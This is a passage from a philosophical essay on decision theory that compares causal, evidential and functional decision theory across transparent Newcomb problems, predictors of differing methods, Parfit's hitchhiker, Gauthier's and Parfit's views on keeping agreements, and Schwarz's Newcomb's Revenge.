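The error rate also keeps EDT from giving an anomalous answer. If a follower of EDT is certain that the predictor is infallible and sees a full box, she gives taking both a probability of zero, so EDT excludes that act and she one-boxes. The predictor foresees this and gives her the million. If the predictor instead makes one mistake in a billion, two-boxing is possible again. It pays $1,000 more given what she sees, so she takes both. The predictor foresees this too, so she almost always finds the box empty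 and gets $999,000 less, even though the error rate is too small for anyone to detect.

By contrast, Fiona, who follows FDT, one-boxes whether or not the predictor can make mistakes, and Carl, the causalist, takes both boxes either way.

### Who is looking at the full box

A theorist can use the essay's weakened assumption to describe the problem from outside. Some people think the chooser should apply it to her own situation, because she might be the predictor's simulation.

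In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a chooser who remembers hiding candy bars from a camp counsellor. The chooser counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and decides that an odd number means one box. To predict this, the predictor would have to know about the candy bars. Aaronson calls predicting the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably could predict everything else about the chooser. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson argues that such a predictor must have a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the person. While the chooser deliberates, he can't rule out being that copy, and if he is, his choice causally affects what is in the box.

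In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate that if a causalist in the original problem gives each possibility a probability of one half, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Neal gets the same figure.

The argument carries over to transparent boxes with a small change. Let *s* be the probability, once she sees two full boxes, that she is the simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the real box. The real chooser then gets $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 she would have taken from beside an empty one (assuming that she one-boxes when she finds it full). If she is the real chooser, one-boxing costs her $1,000. A causalist should one-box when

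*s* × $999,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000

which holds whenever *s* is greater than 1 in 1,000. At one half, one-boxing is ahead by $499,000. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* likewise concludes that even a rather small chance of being the simulation would be enough.

A causalist who accepts this can't comfortably plan to take both boxes either. If the simulation is accurate and she is about to take both, then the simulation also takes both, the real box is empty, and only the simulation sees a full box. Since she sees a full box, she should conclude that she is the simulation, which gives her an overwhelming reason to one-box.

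The same reasoning gives the right answer under the empty-box rule. The predictor simulates only someone who sees an empty box, so a chooser who sees a full one knows that she is real and takes both. If she sees an empty one, she may be the simulation, so she leaves the thousand. This is the contrarian's plan, which was the best policy in the table. Under the unconditional rule, the causalist might go wrong. The predictor simulates her with a full box and with an empty one, and if she expects to take both boxes in each simulation, changing her choice in just one won't get the real box filled. This is consistent with a general result that Cooper and colleagues prove. Under certain conditions, a causalist with suitable beliefs about where she is could always settle on the best policy, but she may also be able to settle on others.

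They also extend the argument to predictors that are often wrong. A predictor of the original kind that is right 75% of the time might toss a coin, simulate the chooser on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. The probability that she is the simulation then depends on how to divide belief between copies, which philosophers have long disputed. One side would say a quarter and the other a third, both far higher than the argument requires.

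This argument has two weak points, and the first is the chooser's motives. The simulation will presumably end soon after it decides, and it will never spend any money. Neal accepts that CDT recommends two-boxing as usual if she would not care about the real chooser on learning that she was the simulation. He thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which she is. He adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-copy would have trouble explaining why she cares about her own future. His view of what to care about is reasonable, but CDT does not include it, and the chooser in the standard problem wants money for herself.

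The other weak point is the assumption that she could be the simulation. The essay on erasure calls people who believe this confused, because a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of her mind that make decisions, and not everything else that makes her who she is. Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. If it would not be, she can tell from having experiences that she is real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with the prediction even if it is not conscious, since it does whatever she does, but a causalist who is sure that she has a body and a real box in front of her has little reason to agree.

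Yudkowsky and Soares don't need Fiona to have any such doubt. She uses the sight of the full box only to pick out which output of her procedure she is choosing, and her body may or may not be running the procedure on that input. The predictor could work through her reasoning with pencil and paper, so nobody inside it has to be conscious.

According to Cooper and colleagues, the difference is in what the chooser influences. On the simulation view, she affects either the prediction or the real choice, depending on which copy she is, whereas Fiona believes she determines both at once.

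A causalist who suspects she is a simulation doesn't know where she is, which gives her an ordinary reason to treat the million as unsettled. Fiona has no such uncertainty but still leaves the full box out of her calculation, so her case for one-boxing rests entirely on the claim that the prediction depends on her procedure.

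## Four predictors: nationality, gene, shrewd judge and full simulation

The predictor's method, not its accuracy, determines whether a prediction depends on how the chooser decides. Suppose four predictors each correctly predict the choices of 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The first uses the chooser's nationality, the second a gene she carries, the third the impression she makes in an hour's conversation, and the fourth a full simulation of her.

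In all four cases, 90% of one-boxers find the big box full and only 10% of two-boxers do. These are group rates, but a chooser wondering which policy to have needs to know how likely *she* would be to find the box full under each. Let *d* be her chance as a one-boxer minus her chance as a two-boxer. With an opaque box, one-boxing is the better policy for her if *d* × M is greater than K, so *d* has to exceed 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. With transparent boxes, the threshold is slightly lower.

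The table gives each theory's advice, first for an opaque big box and then for one that is visibly full.

| Predictor's method | *d* | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0 | Two-box, two-box | Two-box, two-box | Two-box, two-box |
| Gene | 0 | Two-box, two-box | One-box, two-box | Two-box, two-box |
| Shrewd judge | Somewhere above 0 | Two-box, two-box | One-box, two-box | One-box, one-box |
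| Full simulation | 0.8 | Two-box, two-box | One-box, two-box | One-box, one-box |

### Traits the chooser was born with

The nationality predictor comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, so the predictor puts the million in the box for Scots and leaves it empty for the English. Suppose equal numbers of each play, and nine in ten follow the national habit. An English two-boxer who had settled on one-boxing would still have found the box empty, because she would still have been English, and a Scot who had settled on two-boxing would still have found the million.

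CDT and FDT both favour two-boxing here. So does EDT, as long as the chooser knows her nationality and the predictor's method, because she can then infer what is in the box and her act adds no news. (A foundling who had no idea where she was born would one-box as an evidentialist, until someone let her see into the box.)

It is a little odd that the Scots one-box at all. FDT gives them no reason to, so they can't be doing it by following FDT correctly. A Scot who one-boxes against this predictor overestimates its insight.

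A defender of FDT might say that some other Scots share the chooser's reasoning. Perhaps a tenth of Scots heard the same fairy tale as children and decide as she does because of it, so if her decision function returned something else, theirs would too. That's possible, but it would only lower the share of one-boxers among Scots from 90% to 80%, and a predictor that fills the box for Scots would have no reason to stop.

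The gene differs from nationality mainly because the chooser doesn't know whether she has it. Eve, who follows EDT, therefore treats her act as evidence about her genes. When the big box is opaque, she expects $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes. Once she can see the million, she takes both boxes. Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT, take both boxes in either version because their decisions don't affect which genes they have.

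Kocurek explains Fiona's reasoning with a similar example, in which some people are born with a brain lesion that causes both cancer and smoking. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser's algorithm in effect causes both her choice and the prediction. But an FDT follower's algorithm doesn't cause a lesion she was born with, so she will smoke if she enjoys it.

But Fiona has to be careful about what she is supposing. If she *learned* that her function returns "one-box", she would have good evidence that she has the gene for one-boxing. If FDT defined dependence by such correlations, it would become an updateless version of EDT, and she would one-box against the gene test. Counting only correlations with other algorithms wouldn't fix this, because the predictor might be a computer program that scans for the gene.

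### Impressions and simulations

The shrewd judge notices some things about the chooser that would have been the same whatever her policy, such as her age and profession. Others, such as how she talks about promises or money, might have been different if she were the sort of person who takes both boxes. Her *d* depends on how much weight the judge gives to each kind.

Fiona's policy doesn't need to have a large effect on the judge's prediction for her to one-box. Suppose her background suggests a one-boxer so strongly that a policy of two-boxing, even with her best acting, would lower her chance of a full box only from 90% to 85%. With transparent boxes, one-boxing is then worth $900,100 and two-boxing $851,000. Fiona leaves the thousand, although the judge would usually have made the same prediction either way. If she were such a good actor that her real policy made no difference to the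 prediction, she would take both boxes. Carl takes both in any case, and Eve one-boxes only if she can't see inside.

MacAskill also mentions a predictor who knows how the chooser has acted before, and he groups it with the nationality predictor because neither runs her algorithm. But the two seem quite different, because her past conduct came from her way of deciding. If that had been different, the predictor would probably have had different conduct to go on. Kocurek's version of FDT requires only that the predictor have some reliable indicator of how her algorithm behaves. Past conduct could be one, but nationality could not, because it would have been the same whichever algorithm she used.

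Suppose the simulation is right only 90% of the time because it copies the chooser faithfully in four games out of five and gives a random answer, which is right half the time, in the rest. If the chooser had settled on the other policy, every faithful run would have given the opposite answer. With transparent boxes, one-boxing is worth $900,100 to Fiona and two-boxing $101,000. Carl would still take both boxes, unless he suspects that he is the simulation.

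### Where the advice changes

MacAskill thinks FDT's advice about these predictors undermines the motivation for FDT. Its supporters wanted a theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and even a predictor slightly better than chance can create a Newcomb problem. Most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithms, so on the most natural reading FDT would favour two-boxing in most Newcomb problems. Abram Demski, who has worked on these theories, suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill replied that the case for one-boxing had never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation.

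Demski's suggestion seems right, and people who were never tempted to one-box by a passport check won't mind it. But it means FDT's supporters can't rely solely on their popular argument that one-boxers end up richer. With transparent boxes, one-boxers facing the nationality predictor average $900,100 and two-boxers $101,000, exactly as they do with the simulation. If being richer on average were enough to show that one-boxing is rational, it would be rational against the nationality predictor too. Fiona must also claim that one-boxers are richer *because* of how they decide.

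MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes abruptly at an arbitrary point. In one of his two arguments for this, a physical process both gives people a tendency to one-box and determines whether there is money in the box. A follower of FDT takes both boxes. MacAskill then adds an agent who uses the process to predict who will one-box, and puts the money in for those people. He presumes that the follower of FDT will now want to one-box because somebody is making a prediction, and he asks why it should matter that the process affects the money through an agent.

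The presence of an agent shouldn't make a difference, and it's not clear that FDT implies that it does. The gene predictor is such an agent, and *d* is zero with or without it. It matters only whether the thing the agent looks at would have been different if the chooser's decision function had returned something else.

His other argument is harder to answer. He imagines a series of cases that begins with the bare physical process. At each step the process becomes slightly more complicated and more like an agent, until it is a full predictor. Fiona takes both boxes at the beginning of the series and one-boxes at the end, so at some step a tiny change in the physical make-up of the process must change what she ought to do.

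A change in advice is not a problem by itself, because every theory that compares expected payoffs has a point where one option overtakes the other. If Carl had some small chance of physically affecting the big box by leaving the small one, he would also switch to one-boxing when that chance passed a tenth of a percentage point. The two options are worth the same at that point, so it hardly matters whether the chance is just above or just below it.

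This defence works for FDT only if *d* can grow gradually. If a physical process either runs Fiona's algorithm or doesn't, then at one step in the series her advantage from one-boxing with an opaque box jumps from minus $1,000 to $799,000, which would be very hard to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for weaker and stronger dependence when the predictor's model is imperfect, so FDT can avoid the jump in principle. But they don't say how to measure that dependence, and nobody has worked out how *d* changes from one step to the next. We would need to know whether a function merely similar to Fiona's would also have returned "two-box" if hers had, which is the unsolved problem of counterpossibles again, now with two functions instead of one.

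### Two calculators

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the foreign calculator displays −4.

If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign machine adds up the numbers and gives the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm. If people there write −4 for what we call four, the two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill says that nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct. They are two physical processes, and we choose how to interpret their displays. Even a predictor who simulates Fiona would then be running her algorithm under one interpretation but not another,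 and her advice would change with the interpretation.

The interpretation doesn't look so arbitrary for the boxes, at least, because the predictor's output determines whether the million dollars goes in the box. Suppose the simulation prints "two-box" whenever Fiona would one-box, and the predictor fills the box whenever the simulation prints "two-box". The label is reversed, but one-boxers still get the million, and we can see that without deciding what the printed words really mean.

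This doesn't answer the second part of MacAskill's objection. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be matched up with the algorithm's states, and there are usually many ways to match them. Some part of the US economy might happen to match Fiona's algorithm. If so, when she imagines her function returning a different output, she also has to imagine a different economy, and the effects of that could outweigh a million dollars.

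Some philosophers have proposed stricter accounts. David Chalmers's requires a system's parts to be organised so that it *would* go through the right states for other inputs too, besides having gone through a matching series once. Very probably nothing in the economy meets that standard for a human mind, but the shrewd judge doesn't meet it either, since he doesn't reproduce the chooser's thinking step by step. An account strict enough to exclude the economy could leave Fiona one-boxing only when she faces something close to a copy of herself.

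### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026 a defender of FDT responded to these objections with a version called pragmatic FDT. It doesn't define when two algorithms are the same. It says that a chooser should count a correlation between her decision and something else only if she can find a mapping between them that is probably real and that she can use. She proceeds in four steps:

1. She works out what a follower of CDT would do and what that is worth.
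2. She looks for mappings that probably hold between her own decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each mapping she finds the best policy, assuming that her adopting a policy also sets what the other process does. She weights the result by her probability that the mapping is real, and uses the causal calculation for the remaining probability.
4. If the best of these policies beats the causal option, she follows it. Otherwise she does what CDT says.

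A mapping here consists of a relabelling *α* of inputs and a relabelling *β* of outputs. If *f* is her decision process and *g* is the other one, she needs *g*(*α*(*x*)) = *β*(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x* that matters to her. For MacAskill's calculators, *α* leaves the sum unchanged and *β* adds or removes a minus sign. Someone who knows this can work out one display from the other, whether or not the machines "really" run the same algorithm. The economy is excluded because nobody has found a mapping between it and a person's brain that the person could use.

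She looks for mappings with ordinary methods. Two copies of a program on different machines are an easy case, and so are two sorting programs that produce the same result through different steps. If she can't see inside a process, she can feed it many different inputs and look for one that makes it diverge from her own process. She can also test a supposed predictor with randomised trials.

Testing on varied inputs is useful because a choice between two options can be matched with anything that has two states. Having the gene could stand for one-boxing and lacking it for two-boxing, and the match would hold for nine people in ten. But if the small box held $2,000,000, the chooser would take both boxes, and so would a faithful simulation of her, while the gene test would give the same result as before.

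The advice of pragmatic FDT changes twice as the predictors become more sophisticated. There is no usable mapping to the chooser's nationality or genes, so she can't influence a prediction based on them and takes both boxes. With a full simulation there is a usable mapping, so she one-boxes. The theory's proponent then imagines a chooser who can tell whether she is in the simulation. Her best policy is to one-box if she is simulated and two-box if she is real, which gets her the whole $1,001,000 because she can influence the prediction without having to one-box in reality.

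The second change doesn't belong in a comparison that holds accuracy fixed. If such a chooser can fool the predictor, it is wrong about her nearly every time, and it can stay 90% accurate overall only if people like her are rare. If the simulation does predict what she will do, she can't follow one policy in the simulation and another in reality.

The first change also seems to come in the wrong place. Pragmatic FDT's proponent expects her to take both boxes against the shrewd judge in most cases, since a human's gut feeling is limited. But consider step 3 with the usual prizes. Let *p* be her probability that the mapping is real. If it is, one-boxing gains her M − K, and if it isn't, one-boxing costs her K. So she should one-box if

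*p*(M − K) > (1 − *p*)K

which comes to *p* > K/M, or 1 in 1,000. A judge who is right nine times in ten about other people probably deserves more credit than that, unless she knows that he relies on fixed signs such as her age. If the big box held only $2,000, she would need *p* to be above a half, and two-boxing against a judge would be much easier to defend.

A more serious problem is that step 3 assumes what Carl denies. A mapping shows that two processes match, but not that Fiona can *set* one by choosing the other. Carl can agree that the simulation gave the same answer he is about to give, and still say that it gave its answer yesterday and he can't do anything about it. Pragmatic FDT's proponent rejects the gene because we would need to see it change with the chooser's decision. The simulation fails that test too, since nobody has seen a finished simulation change when a person makes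 up her mind. Followers of FDT have to say that the simulation *would have been* different if she had chosen differently, which is the claim they were supposed to be defending.

When the boxes are transparent, step 3 leads Fiona to leave the thousand only if she also rates whole policies without first updating on what she sees. Finding a mapping gives her no reason to do that, so a follower of updateful FDT could accept the mapping and still take both boxes. Pragmatic FDT is still an improvement because it gives her a way to find out which predictors track her way of deciding, but it doesn't give Carl a reason to care about that once the box is full.

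### Being classified and influencing the classification

The nationality predictor and the simulation would have similar-looking past results, but the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe, which assigns policies at random, would distinguish them. Suppose half the subjects are Scots, the boxes are transparent, and everyone takes the thousand if the big box is empty. With the nationality predictor, subjects assigned to one-box and those assigned to two-box would both find the big box full half the time, so one-boxers would average $500,500 and two-boxers $501,000. With the simulation, one-boxers would average $900,100 and two-boxers $101,000.

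Even someone who can influence how the predictor classifies her may have no reason to one-box. If the predictor identifies Scots by ear, an English chooser who can put on a convincing Glasgow accent can get the box filled. Carl would happily do this if he heard about the game in time. But the accent works equally well whether the English chooser then takes one box or both, so she should take both. One-boxing is the better policy only if her willingness to leave the thousand gets the box filled.

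## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying after the rescue

Some philosophers who would take both boxes would still give up the thousand dollars in a story with almost the same structure. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He offers to take her to town if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He will have no way to make her pay once she is safe, but he is good at spotting lies, and he will leave her behind if he thinks she wouldn't pay. He takes her to town. Should she pay when she gets to the cash machine?

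The philosopher Derek Parfit published the original story in 1984, and decision theorists now call it Parfit's hitchhiker. In his version, the traveller's car breaks down at midnight, and the traveller can't lie convincingly because a blush or a tone of voice always gives the lie away. The cash machine comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, in whose version the driver is right 99% of the time and being left to die counts as a loss of $1,000,000.

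Carl, the causalist, keeps the money, since he is already in town and paying would only make him poorer. Eve, who follows EDT, also keeps hers, because once she is in town, learning that she was about to pay would be bad news. Both could work this out in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. Fiona, who follows FDT, would pay. She can honestly promise to do so, and the driver nearly always gives her a lift.

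### From the boxes to the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. The parts correspond like this:

| Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| The predictor fills the big box if it expects the chooser to leave the small one on seeing both full | The driver gives the traveller a lift if he expects her to pay on reaching town |
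| Seeing the big box full | Being in town |
| Leaving the small box | Paying the $1,000 |
| Taking both boxes | Keeping the $1,000 |
| Finding the big box empty and taking the small one | Staying in the desert, with nobody to pay |

The payoffs correspond too. The traveller loses $1,000,000 if the driver leaves her, $1,000 if he rescues her and she pays, and nothing if he rescues her and she doesn't. Adding $1,001,000 to each figure gives $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, the amounts a chooser can win from the boxes if she takes the thousand whenever the big box is empty. Adding the same sum to every outcome doesn't change how they compare, so the earlier calculations all carry over.

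Few human drivers could be right 99% of the time. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, works through the case with a driver who is right 70% of the time:

- **Someone who would pay:** 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700
- **Someone who would refuse:** 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.3 × $0 = −$700,000

The payer is better off by $399,300 on average, because she has a 70% chance of surviving and the refuser only 30%. With these stakes, paying is better on average if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.025%, the same threshold as for the boxes.

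Carl can accept all of these figures and still point out that someone who has reached town has already survived.

### What the mapping leaves out

If the two problems are equivalent, it is odd to pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may be responding to how each story is told. The box story makes the money vivid, while the hitchhiker story emphasizes the prospect of dying in the desert. They add that the hitchhiker story has moral overtones, since someone who refuses to pay betrays the person who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing don't deserve much trust.

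But the two cases differ in morally relevant ways. The traveller has made a promise, unlike the chooser in front of the boxes, and she probably feels grateful. The driver has spent time and fuel on her and will lose money if she cheats him, whereas the chooser can take the small box without leaving anyone worse off. The traveller also heard the terms and agreed to them before the driver decided whether to rescue her, a chance the chooser may never have had.

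If the traveller values keeping her word or repaying the driver at more than $1,000, even Carl's theory favours paying. The case tests the theories only if she cares about nothing but her survival and her money, and that is hard to remember while imagining the driver waiting by the machine.

We can try to remove the moral features. Suppose the driver finds the traveller unconscious, judges from her diary that she would pay, and takes her to a hospital. She first hears about the $1,000 when she wakes up, so she has promised nothing. Suppose also that the driver is replaced by an automatic ambulance that nobody owns, which makes the same prediction and then displays a request that she put the $1,000 through a shredder. This case is much closer to the transparent boxes, and it is no longer obvious that she should pay. I expect many people who would pay the driver would refuse to shred the money.

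Intuitions about the driver therefore support one-boxing less than the equivalence suggests. Anyone who would still use the shredder, because most people who wouldn't are left to die by the ambulance, has the same reason to leave the small box behind.

The driver's skill also differs slightly from the predictor's, because a lie detector responds to whether the traveller means what she says. The driver catches Carl and Eve only because they know their own theories well enough to foresee what they will do. Someone who had never thought about the problem could promise in good faith, get her lift, and then change her mind at the cash machine because she saw no reason to pay. The two problems are equivalent only if the driver can predict what the traveller will do, and not just detect what she expects to do.

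### Arguments for paying that don't rely on intuition

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the small box that apply equally to paying the driver. In one, they note that Carl and Eve would both bind themselves to pay if they could, for instance by signing an enforceable contract in the desert. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Topper adds that binding oneself usually has a drawback, while Fiona gets the same benefit without it because she would freely choose to pay.

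Yudkowsky and Soares also object that Eve would pay to avoid seeing what is in the big box. They think a rational person should never expect to lose by learning more. Their last argument is that people like Fiona do better. They ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter. They argue that followers of every theory would be glad to hear that she followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. They say this argument gives the other two their force.

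### A population of choosers

Topper wanted to settle the matter by experiment instead of philosophical argument, so he simulated the transparent Newcomb problem on a computer. The simulation started with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent played 100 rounds against a predictor with 99% accuracy. The big box held 10,000 or nothing, and the small box held 1,000. An agent that found the big box empty took the small one.

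After each generation, the program copied a random 1% of the agents, weighted toward those that had earned more, and removed another 1%, weighted toward those that had earned less. It also reassigned 0.1% of the population to a random type, as a kind of mutation. The main run lasted 100 generations.

At these settings, an FDT agent earns 9,910 per round on average and a CDT agent earns 1,100. The FDT agents quickly took over. If one applies the copying and removal rules to these averages and ignores luck, the FDT share rises from 50% to about 85% after 50 generations and about 99% after 100. Topper found that FDT agents took over within 200 generations even when the population started with only CDT agents, because mutation supplied the first few FDT agents.

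Topper then did six runs of 500 generations with random settings. The payoffs could be anything from 1 to 1,000,000, as long as the big box held more than the small one, and the predictor's accuracy could be anything from 50% to 100%. FDT agents quickly dominated in three of the six runs, roughly as one would expect. With accuracy *p*, one-boxing is the better policy only if the small prize is less than 2 − 1/*p* times the large one, which holds for about 61% of settings drawn this way. In the rest, FDT agents take both boxes like CDT agents, so neither type has an advantage.

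The simulation shows which policy spreads when every predictor rewards one-boxing, but a causalist could have predicted the result from the payoffs. Predictors that rewarded two-boxing would favour two-boxers. The program also selects for behaviour, whatever theory lies behind it, so agents with no theory, just a habit of leaving the small box when both are full, would have spread as fast as the FDT agents.

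The result also depends on which rounds the program counts. CDT agents earned 10% more than FDT agents in rounds with a full box, so CDT would have spread, though slowly, if reproduction had depended only on those rounds. Topper counted every round, which is reasonable for a model of evolution but won't persuade Schwarz, who would compare choosers in the same situation.

Topper thinks the result applies to ordinary life, where people treat others somewhat better for being trustworthy and are somewhat better than chance at judging who is. Topper argues that humans can partly read each other's intentions, since otherwise poker would only involve studying the cards. But people can also bluff, and none of the simulated agents could. A third type of agent that looked like an FDT agent to the predictor but took both boxes would have earned 10,900 per round, about 10% more than the FDT agents, and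 would eventually have displaced them.

### Gauthier's case for keeping agreements

The philosopher David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, considers someone who can't bluff that well. He adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. Suppose my crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better by harvesting together than alone. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am selling my farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so I have no reputation to protect, and I don't care about you. Once you have helped me, helping you would take work and gain me nothing. You are also good at judging sincerity, and I am bad at deceiving people.

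Gauthier has the farmer give an "assurance" instead of a promise, to keep morality out of the story. The farmer's only aim is for his life to go as well as possible. If he always chooses whatever will make the rest of his life go best, he won't return the help. He knows this beforehand, so he can't sincerely say that he will, and both farmers harvest alone. The traveller who would refuse to pay can't sincerely say that he'll pay either, and he has much more to lose.

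Gauthier rejects the reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do here, because being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that being weak or clumsy does. A rational person chooses among the acts possible for her, and returning the help is one of them. If her way of choosing predictably makes her life go worse, he thinks the fault is in the way of choosing.

Gauthier proposes to judge ways of deliberating by their overall effect on how well one's life goes, including the effects of the acts they lead to and of the acts they make possible. Only a farmer who would return the help can give a sincere assurance that he will, so his way of deliberating is better. Gauthier calls an act rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, so returning the help is rational even though the farmer would gain by not doing so. The farmer could give a sincere assurance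 and later break it, but he can't plan to do both, because someone who plans to break an assurance isn't sincere in giving it.

This extends a view that Gauthier called constrained maximization in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to do the same, and otherwise pursues her own interests. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that acquiring this disposition is rational because it brings the most utility one can practically get in dealings with such people, and that acting on it once acquired is rational too.

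Gauthier reaches Fiona's answer without her unusual hypotheticals. He thinks the traveller should pay because paying was part of the best plan she could sincerely adopt in the desert, so he doesn't need to say that the driver would have left her behind if she were now to refuse. This makes his argument easier to accept for the hitchhiker than for the boxes, where the chooser may never have adopted a plan.

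He also adds a condition that UDT lacks. A person can rationally commit to an act only if she expects performing it to leave her better off than if she had made no commitment. The traveller easily meets this condition, since she will be $1,000 poorer but alive. In counterfactual mugging, someone who hands over $100 when the coin lands tails gets nothing for it, and she could have foreseen this when she made the commitment. Gauthier's condition, as he states it here, seems to rule out paying, though a follower of UDT would pay.

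### Parfit's coconut

The inventor of the hitchhiker did not accept Gauthier's argument. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, agrees that it can be in our interests to be trustworthy, and rational to make ourselves so. He denies that acting on the disposition must then be rational in self-interested terms. He tests three versions of Gauthier's view, which differ in when it is rational to act on a disposition:

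- (A) when we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better;
- (B) when we have reason to believe that acquiring it did make our lives go better;
- (C) when we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now.

Parfit argues against (A) by imagining that you and I are on a desert island and cannot deceive each other. You have a bomb, always carry out your threats, and use them to make me your slave. I free myself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, so that threatening me is pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. By (A), it is rational for me to refuse and die. According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later moved to (B), under which I can rationally give up the coconut because my disposition has turned out to be a disaster.

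Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats had saved my life earlier. Acquiring the disposition did make my life go better, so by (B) I should still refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach and I would soon be free. Parfit asks why I should die out of loyalty to a disposition just because it was once useful.

Version (C) avoids this, but it gives the wrong result for Gauthier in the hitchhiker case. Being trustworthy helped the traveller when she made the agreement in the desert, but in town it only costs her money, and she would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to walk away. So if the principle is strong enough to require her to pay, it also seems to require the islander to die for a coconut.

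Parfit adapts another example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill my children one by one unless I open my safe. I take a drug that makes me temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows its effects, sees that threats can no longer move me. While insane, I burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts does me no good, since the robber was already convinced. Parfit says that Gauthier must still call the burning rational, because it results from an advantageous disposition. He calls such cases "rational irrationality", and he thinks the same description fits people who keep an agreement when doing so is worse for them, because they have made themselves trustworthy.

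The drug example is a good objection to judging acts by the dispositions behind them, but a weaker objection to a theory that judges policies. The robber gave up because he expected me to keep the safe shut, and he would have given up whether or not I went on to burn anything. Fiona would keep the safe shut and leave the manuscripts alone if she could. Parfit calls the acts "merely the unwelcome side-effects" of a good disposition. That is true of the burning, but it is harder to say of the traveller's payment, which is what the driver was trying to predict. The coconut case is more difficult for Fiona, because refusing threats is what made the islander's disposition useful.

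Parfit also argues that a theory isn't true just because believing it is good for us. He credits Shelly Kagan with one form of this objection. Suppose that, on the ordinary self-interest theory, we should believe Gauthier's theory because we would be better off if we did. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, since the two conflict. If the self-interest theory is false, this is no evidence that Gauthier's is true. Parfit adds that a demon might reward people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, but the reward would not make the belief true.

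The same objection applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the beloved daughter. Her parents may have good reason to hope she follows FDT, but if the demon were around, they would also have good reason to hope she believed in the bow tie.

Gauthier's best reply is that acts and beliefs are different. A useful belief can still be false, because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it. He denies that acts have a comparable standard, separate from good deliberation, by which keeping the $1,000 would be correct. Parfit thinks they do, because he holds that a self-interested person should do what she can expect to be best for her at the time. The hitchhiker case doesn't settle who is right. But Gauthier has to explain why the deliberation he recommends is good and not just profitable, and the fact that people who use it get home isn't enough to show that.

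Parfit says that he and Gauthier agree on which dispositions to acquire. Both would advise the traveller to become trustworthy if she can, and if she succeeds she will probably pay. Their dispute could still affect her, because if she believes that paying would be irrational, she may find it harder to become someone who would pay, and the driver may notice. Parfit allows that believing Gauthier's theory might then be in her interests, but he would call the belief a useful illusion.

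## Newcomb's Revenge: the predictor who rewards two-boxers

People who would pay the driver are more likely to get out of the desert, because the driver is looking for people who pay. In 2022 Schwarz described a demon who rewards two-boxers instead. In his case, Newcomb's Revenge, the small box holds $1,000 as usual and the chooser can't see into the big one. The demon has predicted what she would do in Newcomb's original problem. It put $1,000,000 in the big box if it predicted that she would two-box there, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would one-box.

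The demon doesn't care what she does with the boxes now in front of her, so she should take both. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all do so. If the demon is never wrong, they leave with very different amounts:

| In Newcomb's original problem she would | In Newcomb's Revenge the big box is | She leaves with |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Empty | $1,000 |
| Two-box | Full | $1,001,000 |

The case also works with transparent boxes if the demon considers what a participant would do on seeing two full boxes in the transparent problem. Fiona, who follows FDT, then gets $1,000, while Carl (CDT) and Eve (EDT) get $1,001,000. Under Schwarz's original wording, Eve also gets only $1,000, because she one-boxes when she can't see inside. If the demon were right 99% of the time, one-boxers would get $11,000 on average and two-boxers would get $991,000.

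### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long teased two-boxers with a question that Lewis used as a title: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers can expect to leave with far more money than two-boxers.
2. If people who choose in one way can expect to end up richer than people who choose in another, and they all have the same aims and beliefs, the way that makes people richer is the more rational.
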